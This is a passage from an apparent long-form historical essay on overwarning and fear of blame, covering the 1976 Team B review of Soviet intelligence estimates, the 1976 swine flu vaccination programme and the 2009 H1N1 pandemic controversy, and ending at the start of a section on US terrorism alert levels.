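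Some of the errors were overestimates. In the late 1960s the agencies said the Soviets might deploy up to 7,000 launchers for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads. In 1972 the Soviets signed a treaty limiting such defences, and they kept a single system near Moscow. Team B mentioned the high ABM forecasts in one line of its report but still described the estimates as consistently too low.

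The strategist Albert Wohlstetter made the grievance public. *Team B* (Pipes, 1986), the panel leader's defense of the panel ten years later, says that Wohlstetter published evidence in 1974 that the agencies had persistently underestimated the Soviet nuclear threat, although the public remembered only the missile gap. At about the same time, the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. Satellites had already counted the weapons, so the new estimate did not add any, but it did suggest that Soviet leaders would give up more for them than the agencies had thought.

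The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, retired officers and public figures who reviewed the agencies' work, was receptive to Wohlstetter's complaint. The fullest neutral account of what followed is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* (1978). In August 1975 the Board's chairman proposed to President Ford that a rival group analyse the same evidence. With the backing of every agency head, William Colby, the CIA's director, put the Board off and suggested that it first study an estimate then in preparation. The Board studied it, found it weak and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

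Bush may have felt he had little choice. Colby had also ordered a review of the CIA's record on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Pipes quotes the Board's executive secretary, Lionel Olmer, who remembered a study of about 75 pages so condemnatory that Bush "had absolutely no option". Olmer worked for the body that wanted the experiment, so he is not a neutral witness. But a director who refused a second opinion after such a review would have looked very bad if the next estimate failed too. (President Ford's officials faced a similar fear of blame that year over a new strain of influenza.)

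### Ten members with one outlook

The experiment had three panels, on Soviet air defences, Soviet missile accuracy, and Soviet strategic objectives. The agencies' regular drafters served as Team A under Howard Stoertz, the CIA officer who had reviewed the missile-gap estimates in 1968. The Senate committee found that the two technical panels contributed constructively, with give and take on both sides. The controversy concerns the objectives panel, which is what most writers mean by "Team B".

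Richard Pipes led Team B. He was a Harvard historian of Russia and a critic of détente, the policy of easing relations with Moscow. His nine colleagues included Paul Nitze, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense; Daniel Graham, who had just retired as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency; John Vogt, a retired Air Force general; and Paul Wolfowitz, a young official at the government's arms control agency. George Keegan, who had once looked for Soviet missiles in medieval monasteries and was by then a major general, was one of the experts who briefed the team.

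The two main accounts differ on who chose the members. The Senate committee wrote that the Board took an active part. Pipes insisted that the CIA ran the search, that he took two names from its list and proposed nine more, and that the agency turned down two of the nine. His account has at least one error, since it says the Board approached President Nixon in early 1975, months after Nixon had resigned. But nobody disputes the basis for selection, which the panel stated at the front of its report. The CIA and the Board deliberately picked people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did.

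The panel's mandate also favored a more alarming conclusion. Its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates indicated, and nobody asked it to consider whether they were less so. When Pipes asked CIA officials whether he was to judge between opposing views or argue for one, they told him to make the strongest case he could if he disagreed with the official estimate.

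The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), a file of minutes, records that on 18 August the members agreed their product would be a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, although the CIA had not yet assembled the panel's library of documents, which was due five days later. Some members already knew the estimates well from earlier jobs. A week later Pipes described the task more carefully, saying the panel would first see whether the evidence allowed a different reading and argue for one only if it did, but the members had begun with their conclusion about the estimate.

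They had twelve weeks, and some had less. The panel admitted that this was too short and that the report suffered for it.

Choosing a panel this way limits what a reader can learn from its verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel of pessimists would find a good case for a darker view 95% of the time if Soviet aims were aggressive and 80% of the time if they were mainly defensive. The likelihood ratio of its verdict is then 95/80, or about 1.2, so a reader who began by thinking aggressive aims 50% likely should move only to 54%. Now suppose a mixed panel would reach the same verdict 80% of the time if Soviet aims were aggressive and 30% of the time if they were mainly defensive. The ratio would be about 2.7, and the same reader should move to 73%. The evidence in a one-sided report can still be good, but the reader has to check it piece by piece.

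Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, in separate views attached to the committee's report, thought the objection missed the purpose of the exercise. The Board wanted to know why the estimates had failed, so it chose people who disagreed with them. A similar exercise in 1962, he wrote, might have called for analysts who had doubted the missile gap. That is a fair defence of using advocates, but advocacy works best when someone argues the other side equally hard. Team A could not do that because it was a committee of all the agencies. Senator Gary Hart pointed out that the Defense Department had more people on it than either the CIA or the State Department. Team B therefore argued for one extreme against a compromise that already included the military's views, and no panel argued for the opposite extreme.

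### What Team B argued

Team B began with method, arguing that satellites and listening posts show what weapons a country has, but not why it built them. Analysts need some idea of the weapons' purpose to interpret them, and if they don't state that idea openly, they fall back on their own country's thinking. Pipes later compared this to a man buying a knife, which means one thing if he is a chef and another if he leads a street gang. In Team B's view, American analysts had quietly assumed that the Soviets, like Americans, saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack, and would rather spend the money on living standards.

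Team B argued that Soviet leaders did not share the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which holds that neither side can gain from a nuclear war because each could destroy the other even after being hit first. Soviet military literature showed no sign of accepting the doctrine and treated nuclear war as something a country might have to fight and could win. Officials in Washington tended to discount such writing as rhetoric. Team B answered that leaders in an authoritarian state cannot tell their own officials things they don't mean without confusing the people who must carry out their orders.

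The members then looked for the same intention in Soviet programmes. American intelligence had identified more than 700 military sites hardened against nuclear attack. The Soviets were also building shelters and training civilians, and Team B wrote that the aim was to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million. The panel saw no reason why they should fail, citing in a footnote a Soviet civil defence manual and calculations by the Strategic Air Command, which had an interest in a large Soviet threat. Team B put the cost of the programme at about a billion dollars a year. That was about four dollars a head for a population of roughly 250 million, which is little for a state that expected its cities to survive a nuclear war.

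The Soviets had usually backed down when a confrontation with the United States threatened to become military. Team B disagreed with the agencies, which saw this as prudence. It thought the Soviets had been cautious because they were weak, and would become less so as their strength grew. It thought the danger might peak between about 1980 and 1983, and wrote that within ten years the Soviets might expect to have enough superiority to make direct military challenges to vital Western interests.

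This argument protected Team B's view from most of the evidence against it. Team B took Soviet restraint to show only that the time had not come, and saw arms control treaties as a way of holding America back. The agencies read even the ABM treaty as a loss of Soviet interest in missile defence, while Team B read it as a sign of respect for the American system. Because Team B's view could explain both caution and aggression, neither gave it much support, but events could test its forecast for the 1980s.

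The report also did not assess how likely the Soviets were to succeed. Team B said it was describing what they wanted, and mentioned in passing "a great deal of evidence" that they were running into difficulties. In private, its members had discussed American strengths. On 9 September Graham told a joint meeting of the panels that the United States had a better economy, better technology and better morale. The omission broke no rule, since the official estimates were not supposed to weigh the two sides either. But readers of a report on Soviet ambitions would want to know whether Graham and Vogt, both members of Team B, thought the Americans were ahead in all three.

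### Weapons nobody had seen

Team B's weakest reasoning concerned Soviet efforts to find American missile submarines. The Soviets could not then track them in the open ocean by sound, and the official estimate gave them "little potential" for doing so in the next ten years. Team B pointed out that the Soviets had spent heavily since the mid-1960s on methods that did not rely on sound. It wrote that after so much effort, "the absence of a deployed system by this time is difficult to understand", and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

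Heavy spending is some evidence that a system might exist, but the failure to find one is evidence against it, as it was with the missing ICBM sites in 1960. The simpler explanation was that the research had not worked. Team B had a better case when it asked for a neutral scientific review of the question, but it also claimed that the estimate implied a zero chance of Soviet success, when the estimate had said "little potential".

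The members resisted this kind of reasoning at least once. On 8 September they discussed whether the Soviets might fire missiles on low, flat paths that would shorten America's warning. According to the CIA minutes, Graham thought the agencies could expect to detect any tests, and he warned against driving intelligence "to prove the negative". Wolfowitz said the Soviets liked to conceal important capabilities. Jasper Welch, a serving Air Force general, answered that they had little to gain by concealing this one. None of the ten weapons papers in the final report deals with the subject.

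In its paper on the Backfire, a new Soviet bomber, the panel handled evidence with more care but still went wrong. The agencies disagreed about whether the Backfire could fly far enough to attack the United States. Vogt, who drafted the paper, argued that the bomber's unrefuelled range hardly mattered, because the Soviets had fitted it for refuelling in the air. He fully set out the contrary evidence that the Soviets had few tanker aircraft, had practised little refuelling, flew mostly short missions and kept the bombers at bases poorly suited to attacks on America. But he expected them to build perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and they were also building the Fencer, a smaller bomber well suited to targets in Europe. Together, he wrote, the two would seem excessive for Europe and China alone.

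Garthoff reports that the Soviets eventually deployed the Backfire for missions in Europe and Asia, as the CIA had expected. He treats the dispute as another case of Americans judging Soviet needs by their own. Team B had a better argument in another of its papers, where it said that the Soviets valued forces for attacking America's allies as highly as forces for attacking America, and believed that greater numbers were always better. By that account, 500 bombers would not have been excessive for Europe and China.

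Team B found a real gap in the official estimate's treatment of the SS-20, a mobile intermediate-range missile. The missile shared its first two stages and its launch equipment with an ICBM, so the Soviets could have turned it into an ICBM by adding a third stage. No agency doubted that this was feasible, but no estimate discussed it. The Soviets instead deployed the SS-20 facing Europe in place of older missiles, as most of the agencies had predicted. Team B was right about what the missile could do but inferred too much about what the Soviets would do with it.

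### The official estimate and the leak

On 26 December 1976 the *New York Times* reported that Team B had turned the official estimate "around 180 degrees". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence called this incorrect. The estimates had been growing more pessimistic since about 1973, before Team B existed. According to Senator Malcolm Wallop, who defended Team B, the 1976 estimate mentioned that the Soviets thought in terms of winning wars, but still judged both sides' forces by the standard of mutual assured destruction. The agencies therefore moved only part of the way toward Team B's view on the largest question.

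Pressure on the drafters is harder to measure. The committee criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. Hart believed the exercise had "intimidated and stifled" more balanced views. Moynihan thought it had opened a closed discussion, and observed that the panel's views had gone from heresy to respectability in official Washington within about a year. Both senators could be right, because an argument can spread through a government either because officials find it convincing or because they find it risky to oppose.

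Team B's conclusions leaked to the public in what the committee called "garbled and one-sided form". Bush and the Board's chairman, Leo Cherne, had told participants to keep them secret. The committee did not find out who had leaked them, and Wallop complained that its report invited readers to blame the panel by asking who had benefited.

The minutes of 2 December, three and a half weeks before the newspaper story, show that the members wanted to influence public opinion as well as the estimate. Pipes said he would urge the Board to make the report as widely available as possible. The members discussed declassifying it, writing articles from open sources, and using the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz feared that opponents would use selective leaks to discredit the panel. People planning a leak might talk like this, but so might people who hoped to publish openly and expected others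 to leak.

Officials who read the full report knew that the panel's members had been chosen for their pessimism. The leak gave the public the panel's conclusion without that warning. Newspaper readers learned that experts with access to the secret evidence had found the Soviet threat much worse than the CIA had said. Moynihan, who sympathised with the panel, noted that the heart of its argument never got into the newspapers. The episode harmed the estimates' reputation without giving the public any way to judge who was right.

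### Pipes's defence and the later record

Pipes answered his critics in *Commentary* magazine in 1986. They had charged that the panel exceeded its mandate by attacking old estimates, and he replied that every official he spoke to had left the scope to him. The minutes partly support him, since they show that Robert Galvin, the Board member in charge of the experiment, approved his plan on 8 September, including the criticism of how the agencies worked. But the Senate committee found that the Board and Bush had agreed on something narrower, an alternative to parts of the 1976 estimate.

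He also denied that the panel had simply recited a shared opinion. The members argued heatedly over the final part of the report and at one point expected to write separate majority and minority statements. In one disagreement recorded in the minutes, Graham said that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a by-product, while Vogt thought that they would rather avoid war and wanted forces so strong that America would hesitate to use nuclear weapons to defend its allies. The published text is closer to Graham's view but concedes that the Soviets wished to avoid a general nuclear war if they could.

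In most of the essay, Pipes argues that outsiders were necessary. He wrote that natural scientists had dominated American nuclear strategy since the late 1950s and expected every country to reach the same logical conclusion about nuclear weapons. In his account, the CIA recruited from the same universities and shared this assumption. The Nixon White House then made things worse by telling estimators to stick to hardware, so judgments about Soviet motives went into the estimates unexamined. He thought an outsider who knew Russian history and read what Soviet officers wrote for each other could see what the experts had missed.

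Finally, Pipes pointed to Soviet behaviour. In the 1970s the Soviets deployed eleven new strategic weapons systems and the United States deployed one. The Soviets had large, accurate missiles with multiple warheads, which Pipes thought could have no purpose except to destroy America's deterrent. They also built air defences and shelters, although mutual assured destruction requires each side to stay vulnerable. By 1982 the American Defense Secretary, Caspar Weinberger, had said publicly that anyone in his job who did not prepare to prevail in a nuclear war deserved impeachment. Pipes thought this marked the end of the old doctrine and explained why Team B was worth remembering. But Weinberger's remark is evidence of American thinking, not of Soviet intentions. By Pipes's own reasoning, a Soviet analyst who read it literally might have concluded that the Americans meant to start a war.

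The most important issue is whether Soviet leaders wanted a war or only planned to win one. Garthoff supports Team B on the planning. From the 1950s the Soviets intended to launch an all-out offensive in Europe if war came, and they might have struck first if they thought a Western attack was imminent. Secret documents from Penkovskiy, the colonel who spied for the CIA, showed Soviet officers debating whether a nuclear war would be long or short. Yet the 1961 estimate that drew on those documents concluded that Soviet leaders saw their forces mainly as a deterrent and did not want a general war. Garthoff adds that Soviet plans always assumed the other side would start the war, and that Soviet intelligence seems to have exaggerated Western aggressiveness considerably.

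The panel was probably right that the Soviets had not adopted American ideas about deterrence, and the agencies should have said so more clearly. It had much less support for the claim that stronger forces would make Soviet leaders willing to challenge the West directly. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 is consistent with growing boldness. But by 1986, the end of the ten years, the Soviet Union had not directly attacked the United States or its allies.

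Earlier predicted dates of peak danger had also passed. An NIE of November 1950 put the peak at about 1952, a White House paper that year put it at mid-1954, and the Air Force warned in December 1960 of a critical 24 months. That last period ended with the Cuban missile crisis, but Garthoff attributes the crisis to Soviet weakness, and the Soviets backed down. These forecasts suggest that people who feared the Soviets tended to place the worst moment a few years ahead, though this does not show that the danger was imaginary.

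The official forecasts then went from too low to too high. A later CIA review found that estimates made after the mid-1970s had overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces. Garthoff sees the same shift in judgements of intentions, with analysts of the late 1970s and early 1980s again inferring aggressive aims from the growth of Soviet forces. Team B may have contributed, but so did the build-up and the memory of the earlier underestimates. The shift began when critics attacked analysts for repeatedly underestimating the threat, as also happened between September 11 and the Iraq war.

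### Conviction, money and deceit

There is strong evidence that Team B's members believed what they wrote. The CIA and the Board chose them because they already held these views, and the ideas were older than the panel. The Air Force had argued in dissents since February 1960 that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, and Garthoff says it repeated the point in most estimates for thirty years. Nothing in the minutes suggests that any member privately thought the Soviets harmless. Vogt's paper on the Backfire includes the best evidence against its conclusion, which someone trying to mislead would probably have left out.

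Hart alleged a political effort to force the estimate into a bleaker view, and said people were using worst-case accounts of the Soviets to justify new weapons. He read the Board's correspondence as showing that it called the estimates deficient because its members disagreed with their conclusions. But wanting to change a government's mind is not dishonest, and the Board had a reasonable complaint about the 1960s.

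The evidence of budget interest is weaker. The estimate could affect tens of billions of dollars of defence spending, as Hart noted. Two of the ten members were Air Force generals, one retired and one serving. The Air Force ran America's air defences, and a Soviet bomber that could reach the country would have strengthened the case for them. The Board that commissioned the exercise included the heads of technology companies, among them TRW, a large defence contractor. These are grounds for counting some participants as interested parties, but no document in the record links a contract or a budget request to anything the panel wrote. Pipes, a historian, had no weapons programme to protect, though he later served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff. The panel recommended that a similar team, with new members each time, review the estimates every second year.

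In August the members of Team B agreed among themselves to write a "lawyer's brief", but in their December report they promised a "responsible, non-partisan evaluation". On the same page they disclosed how they had been selected, so the officials who commissioned the report could not have been fooled. The documents show this inconsistency in how the members described their work, but they do not show deceit about the Soviet Union.

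Team B itself judged motives on circumstantial evidence. It noted that the agencies' judgments about Soviet ABM spending had changed between 1967 and 1972 in step with American policy on missile defence. It called this "a strong circumstantial case" for politically influenced intelligence, though it did not claim that anyone had ordered the changes. Hart drew the same kind of inference about Team B. Both noted that their opponents' conclusions suited a policy, but neither could show that anyone had written something he did not believe.

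The agencies' fear of blame had a long history. Garthoff writes that estimators had often leaned towards the worst plausible case, because an underestimate might bring disaster and an overestimate only "over insurance". In the 1960s, however, they underestimated the Soviet ICBM force, and the Board's campaign reminded them what could follow from such a mistake. If they then raised their forecasts to avoid another review like it, that was defensive overwarning. No one has produced a memo showing this motive, and the Soviet build-up also gave them honest reasons to raise the forecasts.

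Team B still has defenders, including the National Institute for Public Policy, a Virginia research organisation that favours strong nuclear forces. In 2025 it reprinted excerpts from the report with an introduction saying that the agencies' assessments had become "divorced from reality". The reprint includes the panel's assurance that it had tried to look at the evidence objectively, but puts an ellipsis in place of the preceding sentence, in which the panel disclosed how its members had been chosen.

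## The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009

On 24 March 1976, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American against a new strain of swine influenza. Doctors had found the strain in a handful of soldiers, and health officials feared a pandemic like the one that killed about half a million Americans in 1918 and 1919. More than 40 million people took the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and officials halted the programme when they began to suspect that the vaccine was paralysing some recipients. In 2009 a different swine influenza did spread around the world, and critics accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of declaring a pandemic to enrich vaccine makers.

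Much more is known about the private reasoning of the officials of 1976 than about that of the Air Force officers or Team B. Joseph Califano, who became Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare in the next administration, asked two Harvard professors, the presidential scholar Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg, to reconstruct the decision. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) drew on official files and on interviews with most of the people involved. The interviewees were unusually frank about blame, but they were recalling events from a year or more earlier, after the programme had become an embarrassment.

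### Fort Dix

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an Army training camp in New Jersey, began falling ill. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) gives the camp's population as 19,000. One sick soldier refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Most of the sick had that winter's ordinary influenza, the Victoria strain. But in February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, found a swine virus in samples from four men, including the one who had died.

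For the first time since the 1920s, swine influenza was known to have infected this many people who had no contact with pigs. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies to it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the strains then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. Scientists also believed that a virus of this kind had caused the 1918 pandemic.

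Some experts thought a pandemic was due. On 13 February 1976 the virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years and that the country should prepare for the next one without delay. Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, set his forecast beside a July 2005 line from the same newspaper, which said another pandemic might be due after 37 years. The next one came in 2009, 41 years after the previous one.

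Doctors then checked for spread and counted thirteen sick men, and blood tests suggested that as many as 500 recruits had caught the virus. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, a memoir by the scientist who then headed the government's infectious disease institute, gives a figure of about 200 and describes the illness as mostly mild. Doctors found no cases in the towns around Fort Dix, at other Army camps or abroad. That was evidence against a coming pandemic, but the influenza season was ending, and some specialists feared that the virus was spreading unnoticed and would break out the following winter.

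### Odds that nobody stated

The CDC's advisory committee on vaccines met on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, while Kilbourne, a guest, thought one very likely. They did not argue about these estimates at the meeting but later shared them with Neustadt and Fineberg. Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, asked what evidence would lead the government to store the vaccine instead of injecting it. Nobody answered, and David Sencer, the CDC's director, who chaired the meeting, did not press the point. The committee agreed that manufacturers should make the vaccine and officials should plan how to give it.

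Sencer's staff had already discussed how the agency would look, and one of them recalled that there was "nothing in this for CDC except trouble". If a pandemic came, millions of people would be angry that they could not get their injections in time, and if it did not, critics would accuse the agency of crying wolf. Dowdle (2006), in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*, quotes an earlier statement of this dilemma by Surgeon General Leroy Burney, who told state health officers in 1957 that they would face criticism "either for doing too much or for doing too little". The CDC's staff therefore feared blame for a false alarm as well as for a miss, and by their account their commitment to preventing disease settled the matter.

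Fear of a miss mattered more to Alexander's question. *Sencer Decides*, the study's chapter on the CDC, reports that a senior colleague warned Sencer about holding back a vaccine. The colleague was either Harry Meyer, who regulated vaccines, or John Seal, who helped run influenza research. He asked Sencer to imagine a deadly pandemic, after which the public would learn that officials had made a vaccine and "put it in the refrigerator". Once the vaccine existed, holding it back would look worse than never having made it. Meyer's bureau had been through a Senate inquiry three years earlier, so he knew what an investigation was like.

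On 13 March Sencer finished a nine-page memorandum for the department to pass up to the President. It set out four options, from doing nothing to a joint public and private programme, which he recommended. Against doing nothing, he wrote that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". This is a fair argument for a low warning threshold if a false alarm costs only money. But Sencer did not weigh deaths or illness from the vaccine against the deaths it might prevent. He proposed to vaccinate 213 million people in three months, for about $134 million, and described the situation as "go or no go", because manufacturers had to order the eggs in which they grew the vaccine within about two weeks. That deadline applied to making the vaccine, but Sencer also applied it to the decision to vaccinate everyone.

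The memorandum called a pandemic a "strong possibility" without giving a figure. When David Mathews, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, asked about the probability at a meeting on 15 March, an official told him it was unknown. Mathews took this to mean more than zero, which he thought was enough. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that a politician could not explain to voters after a pandemic that the odds had been only two or five per cent.

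Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that, according to projections, the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". Five days earlier, most of the committee's members had thought a pandemic unlikely, and few had expected a severe one. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and the chance that a pandemic would be as bad as 1918 was also 2%, the chance of one that bad was 1 in 2,500. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer's case may have moved Mathews, that he may not have thought it through, or that he may have wanted to impress the budget director. The last would be threat inflation in a good cause, but the evidence doesn't show that he disbelieved what he wrote. He also sent colleagues copies of a new book about the 1918 pandemic.

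### Why Ford's advisers thought he could not refuse

Ford met his advisers on 22 March. The budget office had prepared a list of uncertainties, in which it noted that officials had confirmed human transmission in only one place and asked for the scientific case against mass vaccination. Theodore Cooper, the government's senior health official, dealt with the list quickly. He refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic, though he once offered "one to 99".

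Ford's aides told him that he had nothing to gain politically. If there was no pandemic, he would have given people sore arms just before the election, and if there was one, nothing he did would be enough. But he was fighting Ronald Reagan for the Republican nomination, and if he rejected Sencer's advice, someone would leak the memorandum. One participant called the memorandum "a gun to our head". Sencer's associates doubted that he had meant to pressure the President and thought he had simply made the strongest case he could.

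Ford wanted to hear any dissent for himself. On 24 March he met a group of scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the polio vaccines, and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed. Every hand went up. He then offered to hear doubts privately in the Oval Office, but nobody came. One of the scientists later regretted his silence. Several believed that Ford had already decided and that the meeting was for show, and Alexander had not been invited. The unanimous vote was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. Ford announced the programme the same day, saying that nobody knew how serious the threat was but that the country could not "take a chance".

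Neustadt and Fineberg concluded that Ford was trying to protect public health, not to win votes. He told them that he preferred to "gamble on the side of caution". His advisers' fear of a leak is good evidence that the prospect of blame narrowed his choices, but not that it changed his mind, since he seems to have wanted the programme anyway.

Several people also had something to gain. Kilbourne had a theory to defend, and he and others saw a chance to show the country what preventive medicine could do. Cooper had been looking for ways to increase public support for vaccination. The CDC depended on federal grants that the Ford administration was trying to limit. Neustadt and Fineberg list these "personal agendas" among the main causes of the decision, though these people also seem to have believed in the danger.

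The vaccine makers were not especially eager. Their insurers refused to cover lawsuits over side effects, which delayed the programme until August 1976, when Congress passed a law making the government liable for such claims. The law also barred the companies from profiting on the swine flu vaccine they sold to the government.

### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three elderly people with heart disease died in Pittsburgh soon after their injections, and nine states suspended the programme. Donald Millar, who managed the programme at the CDC, correctly pointed out that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans aged 70 to 74 died on any given day, so some would die just after an injection by chance. He had not warned anyone of this in advance.

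In November doctors in Minnesota and elsewhere began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had taken the vaccine. The risk seemed to be about eleven times greater with vaccination than without, but it was still small, at about 1 case in 105,000 vaccinations and 1 death in 2 million. On 16 December the government suspended the programme, which had vaccinated more than 40 million civilians, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season. Kilbourne's *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* gives 43 million. At the rates estimated then, 40 million vaccinations would have caused about 380 cases of paralysis and 20 deaths. During the programme the CDC learned of only one human case of swine influenza that it could not trace directly to pigs.

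In February 1977 the new administration removed Sencer. Officials felt he had run the CDC for too long and that swine flu had made him less effective, but many of his colleagues believed he had been fired for doing his job. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists regarded as above suspicion, and that it had now "lost its innocence". The staff who had feared being accused of crying wolf had judged the risk correctly. Sencer and his superiors had expected a miss to hurt them far more than a false alarm, but the false alarm also did them serious damage.

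### Overwarning or precaution

Whether the alarm was too strong depends on the threshold, C/(C + L), which changes with what one counts as harm. According to Sencer's memorandum, the 1968 pandemic killed more than 33,000 people in the United States and cost the country $3.2 billion. If the next pandemic were as bad and vaccinating everyone prevented half the damage, the programme would save $1.6 billion. It would cost $134 million, so failing to act would leave the country about $1.47 billion worse off if the pandemic came. In money alone, the threshold is 134/(134 + 1,466), or about 8%.

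Counting deaths gives a much lower threshold. At 1 death in 2 million, vaccinating 213 million people would kill about 107, and in a pandemic like that of 1968 it would save 16,500. The programme would therefore be expected to save more lives than it took if the chance of such a pandemic were above 107/16,500, or about 0.6%. An expert who put the chance at 2% could have supported the programme to save lives, even allowing for a side effect that nobody had measured in March. The public might well have wanted the vaccine at those odds, so it is hard to call the decision to make it defensive overwarning, although several of the decision-makers feared blame.

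The decision to inject everyone before a second outbreak is harder to defend. The government would pay for the vaccine whether it used it or not, so the choice was between vaccinating at once and waiting. If waiting would lose a fifth of the lives that the vaccine could save, or 3,300, then vaccinating at once was justified only if the chance of a pandemic was above 107/3,300, or about 3%. Suppose that the chance was 10% in March, and that if a pandemic was coming, doctors had an 80% chance of finding another outbreak by October. They found none, which should have lowered the chance of a pandemic to about 2%. (The probability of a pandemic with no outbreak found by October was 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, against 0.9 for no pandemic, and 0.02/0.92 is about 2%.) On these figures the government should have waited.

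If waiting would lose half the lives instead of a fifth, the threshold falls to about 1.3%, and vaccinating at once is justified again. The dispute was therefore largely about how quickly the country could vaccinate people after an outbreak. CDC staff thought air travel would spread the virus before the vaccine, which took two weeks to work, could protect anyone. Kilbourne continued to believe that immediate vaccination was right given the science of the time. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Neustadt and Fineberg agreed with them, concluding that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake", though manufacturing could reasonably start at the first hint of a killer virus.

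Reuel Stallones, a member of the advisory committee, described its reasoning as a table with four boxes, in which public health suffered avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and there was no programme. This amounts to setting C at zero in the formula, which makes the threshold zero too. Any chance of a pandemic then justifies vaccinating everyone, and no amount of reassuring evidence justifies stopping. Officials had told Ford only that the probability was unknown, so he had no figure to lower as the months passed without another case.

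### The accusations of 2009

In April 2009 doctors identified a new H1N1 influenza virus of swine origin in Mexico and the United States. That June, Government Executive's *Flu's Fine Line* (2009) compared President Obama's position to Ford's, since he too risked either neglecting public health or giving people a vaccine they did not need. But this virus was certainly spreading. When Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, declared a pandemic on 11 June, 74 countries had reported nearly 30,000 confirmed cases. She said she expected the pandemic to be moderately severe, at least at first.

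Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths by the time the WHO declared the 2009 pandemic over in August 2010. This was a large undercount, because most victims were never tested. In 2012 Dawood and colleagues, in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*, estimated about 150,000 to 575,000 deaths in the first year, four-fifths of them among people under 65. That is similar to the toll then usually given for seasonal influenza, though the victims were much younger. Many governments had bought far more vaccine than they used.

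Critics objected to the word "pandemic" itself. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that health officials apply the term according to how far a disease has spread, not how many people it kills. But until May 2009 a WHO web page had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths, and the agency removed that description weeks before declaring a pandemic. Critics suspected that it had lowered the standard to declare one. The declaration had financial consequences because some governments had signed contracts with vaccine makers that took effect when the WHO announced phase 6, its highest alert level.

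Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor and politician, took the charge to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body separate from the European Union. In June 2010 its health committee published a report by the British member of parliament Paul Flynn, who criticised the WHO's secrecy and said the alarm had wasted public money and frightened people without good reason. The same month, an investigation by Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter in the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, found that three scientists who helped write the WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic vaccines and antiviral drugs had done paid work for companies that made such products. The scientists had declared these ties elsewhere, but the WHO had not published them with the guidance. The WHO was also keeping secret the names of the members of the emergency committee that advised Chan on the declaration.

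These findings showed that some advisers were interested parties and that the WHO had hidden this from the public, but not that anyone had changed their advice for money. When the WHO finally named the emergency committee in August 2010, it disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest.

By then Chan had asked a committee of outside experts to review the agency's response. Its chairman, Harvey Fineberg, had studied the 1976 programme with Neustadt. The committee interviewed WHO staff, the agency's advisers and drug industry representatives, and read internal documents. In its May 2011 report, it said it had found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions or tried to. It also argued that an agency that wanted to set off the vaccine contracts would have announced phase 6 as early as it could, but the WHO waited until the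 virus was undeniably spreading through communities in more than one region of the world. The committee still criticised the agency for handling conflicts of interest poorly and for keeping its advisers' names secret.

The timing is better evidence than the interviews, since people who had taken money to shape a decision would probably deny it. But several governments had urged the WHO in May to consider severity before declaring a pandemic, so the delay may show only that their pressure was stronger than any from industry. The inquiry could reveal little about influence that left no written record, or that had worked years earlier, when companies paid for research and consulting by the scientists whom the WHO would later ask for advice. Such a scientist could give honest advice and still lean towards vaccines and drugs. The WHO had also chosen its own reviewers.

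The committee thought that critics who inferred hidden commercial motives overlooked how strongly public health officials want to prevent disease. Fineberg and Neustadt had explained the CDC's 1976 decision in much the same way. This explanation fits what officials in both periods said about themselves, but it does not rule out self-interest, because in 1976 some of the people who most sincerely wanted to prevent disease also had careers and programmes that stood to gain from the alarm.

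## Terrorism alerts in the United States, 2002–2004

The Homeland Security Advisory System was a colour-coded scale that the United States government used from 2002 to 2011 to tell the public the risk of a terrorist attack. President George W. Bush created it in March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks. Its levels were green (low risk), blue (general), yellow (significant), orange (high) and red (severe). By January 2004 the government had raised the level from yellow to orange five times, and no attack in the United States had followed. Some critics thought officials were raising the level to protect themselves from blame if an attack came. Others thought the White House was frightening voters ahead of the 2004 election.

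### Who chose the colour and who paid

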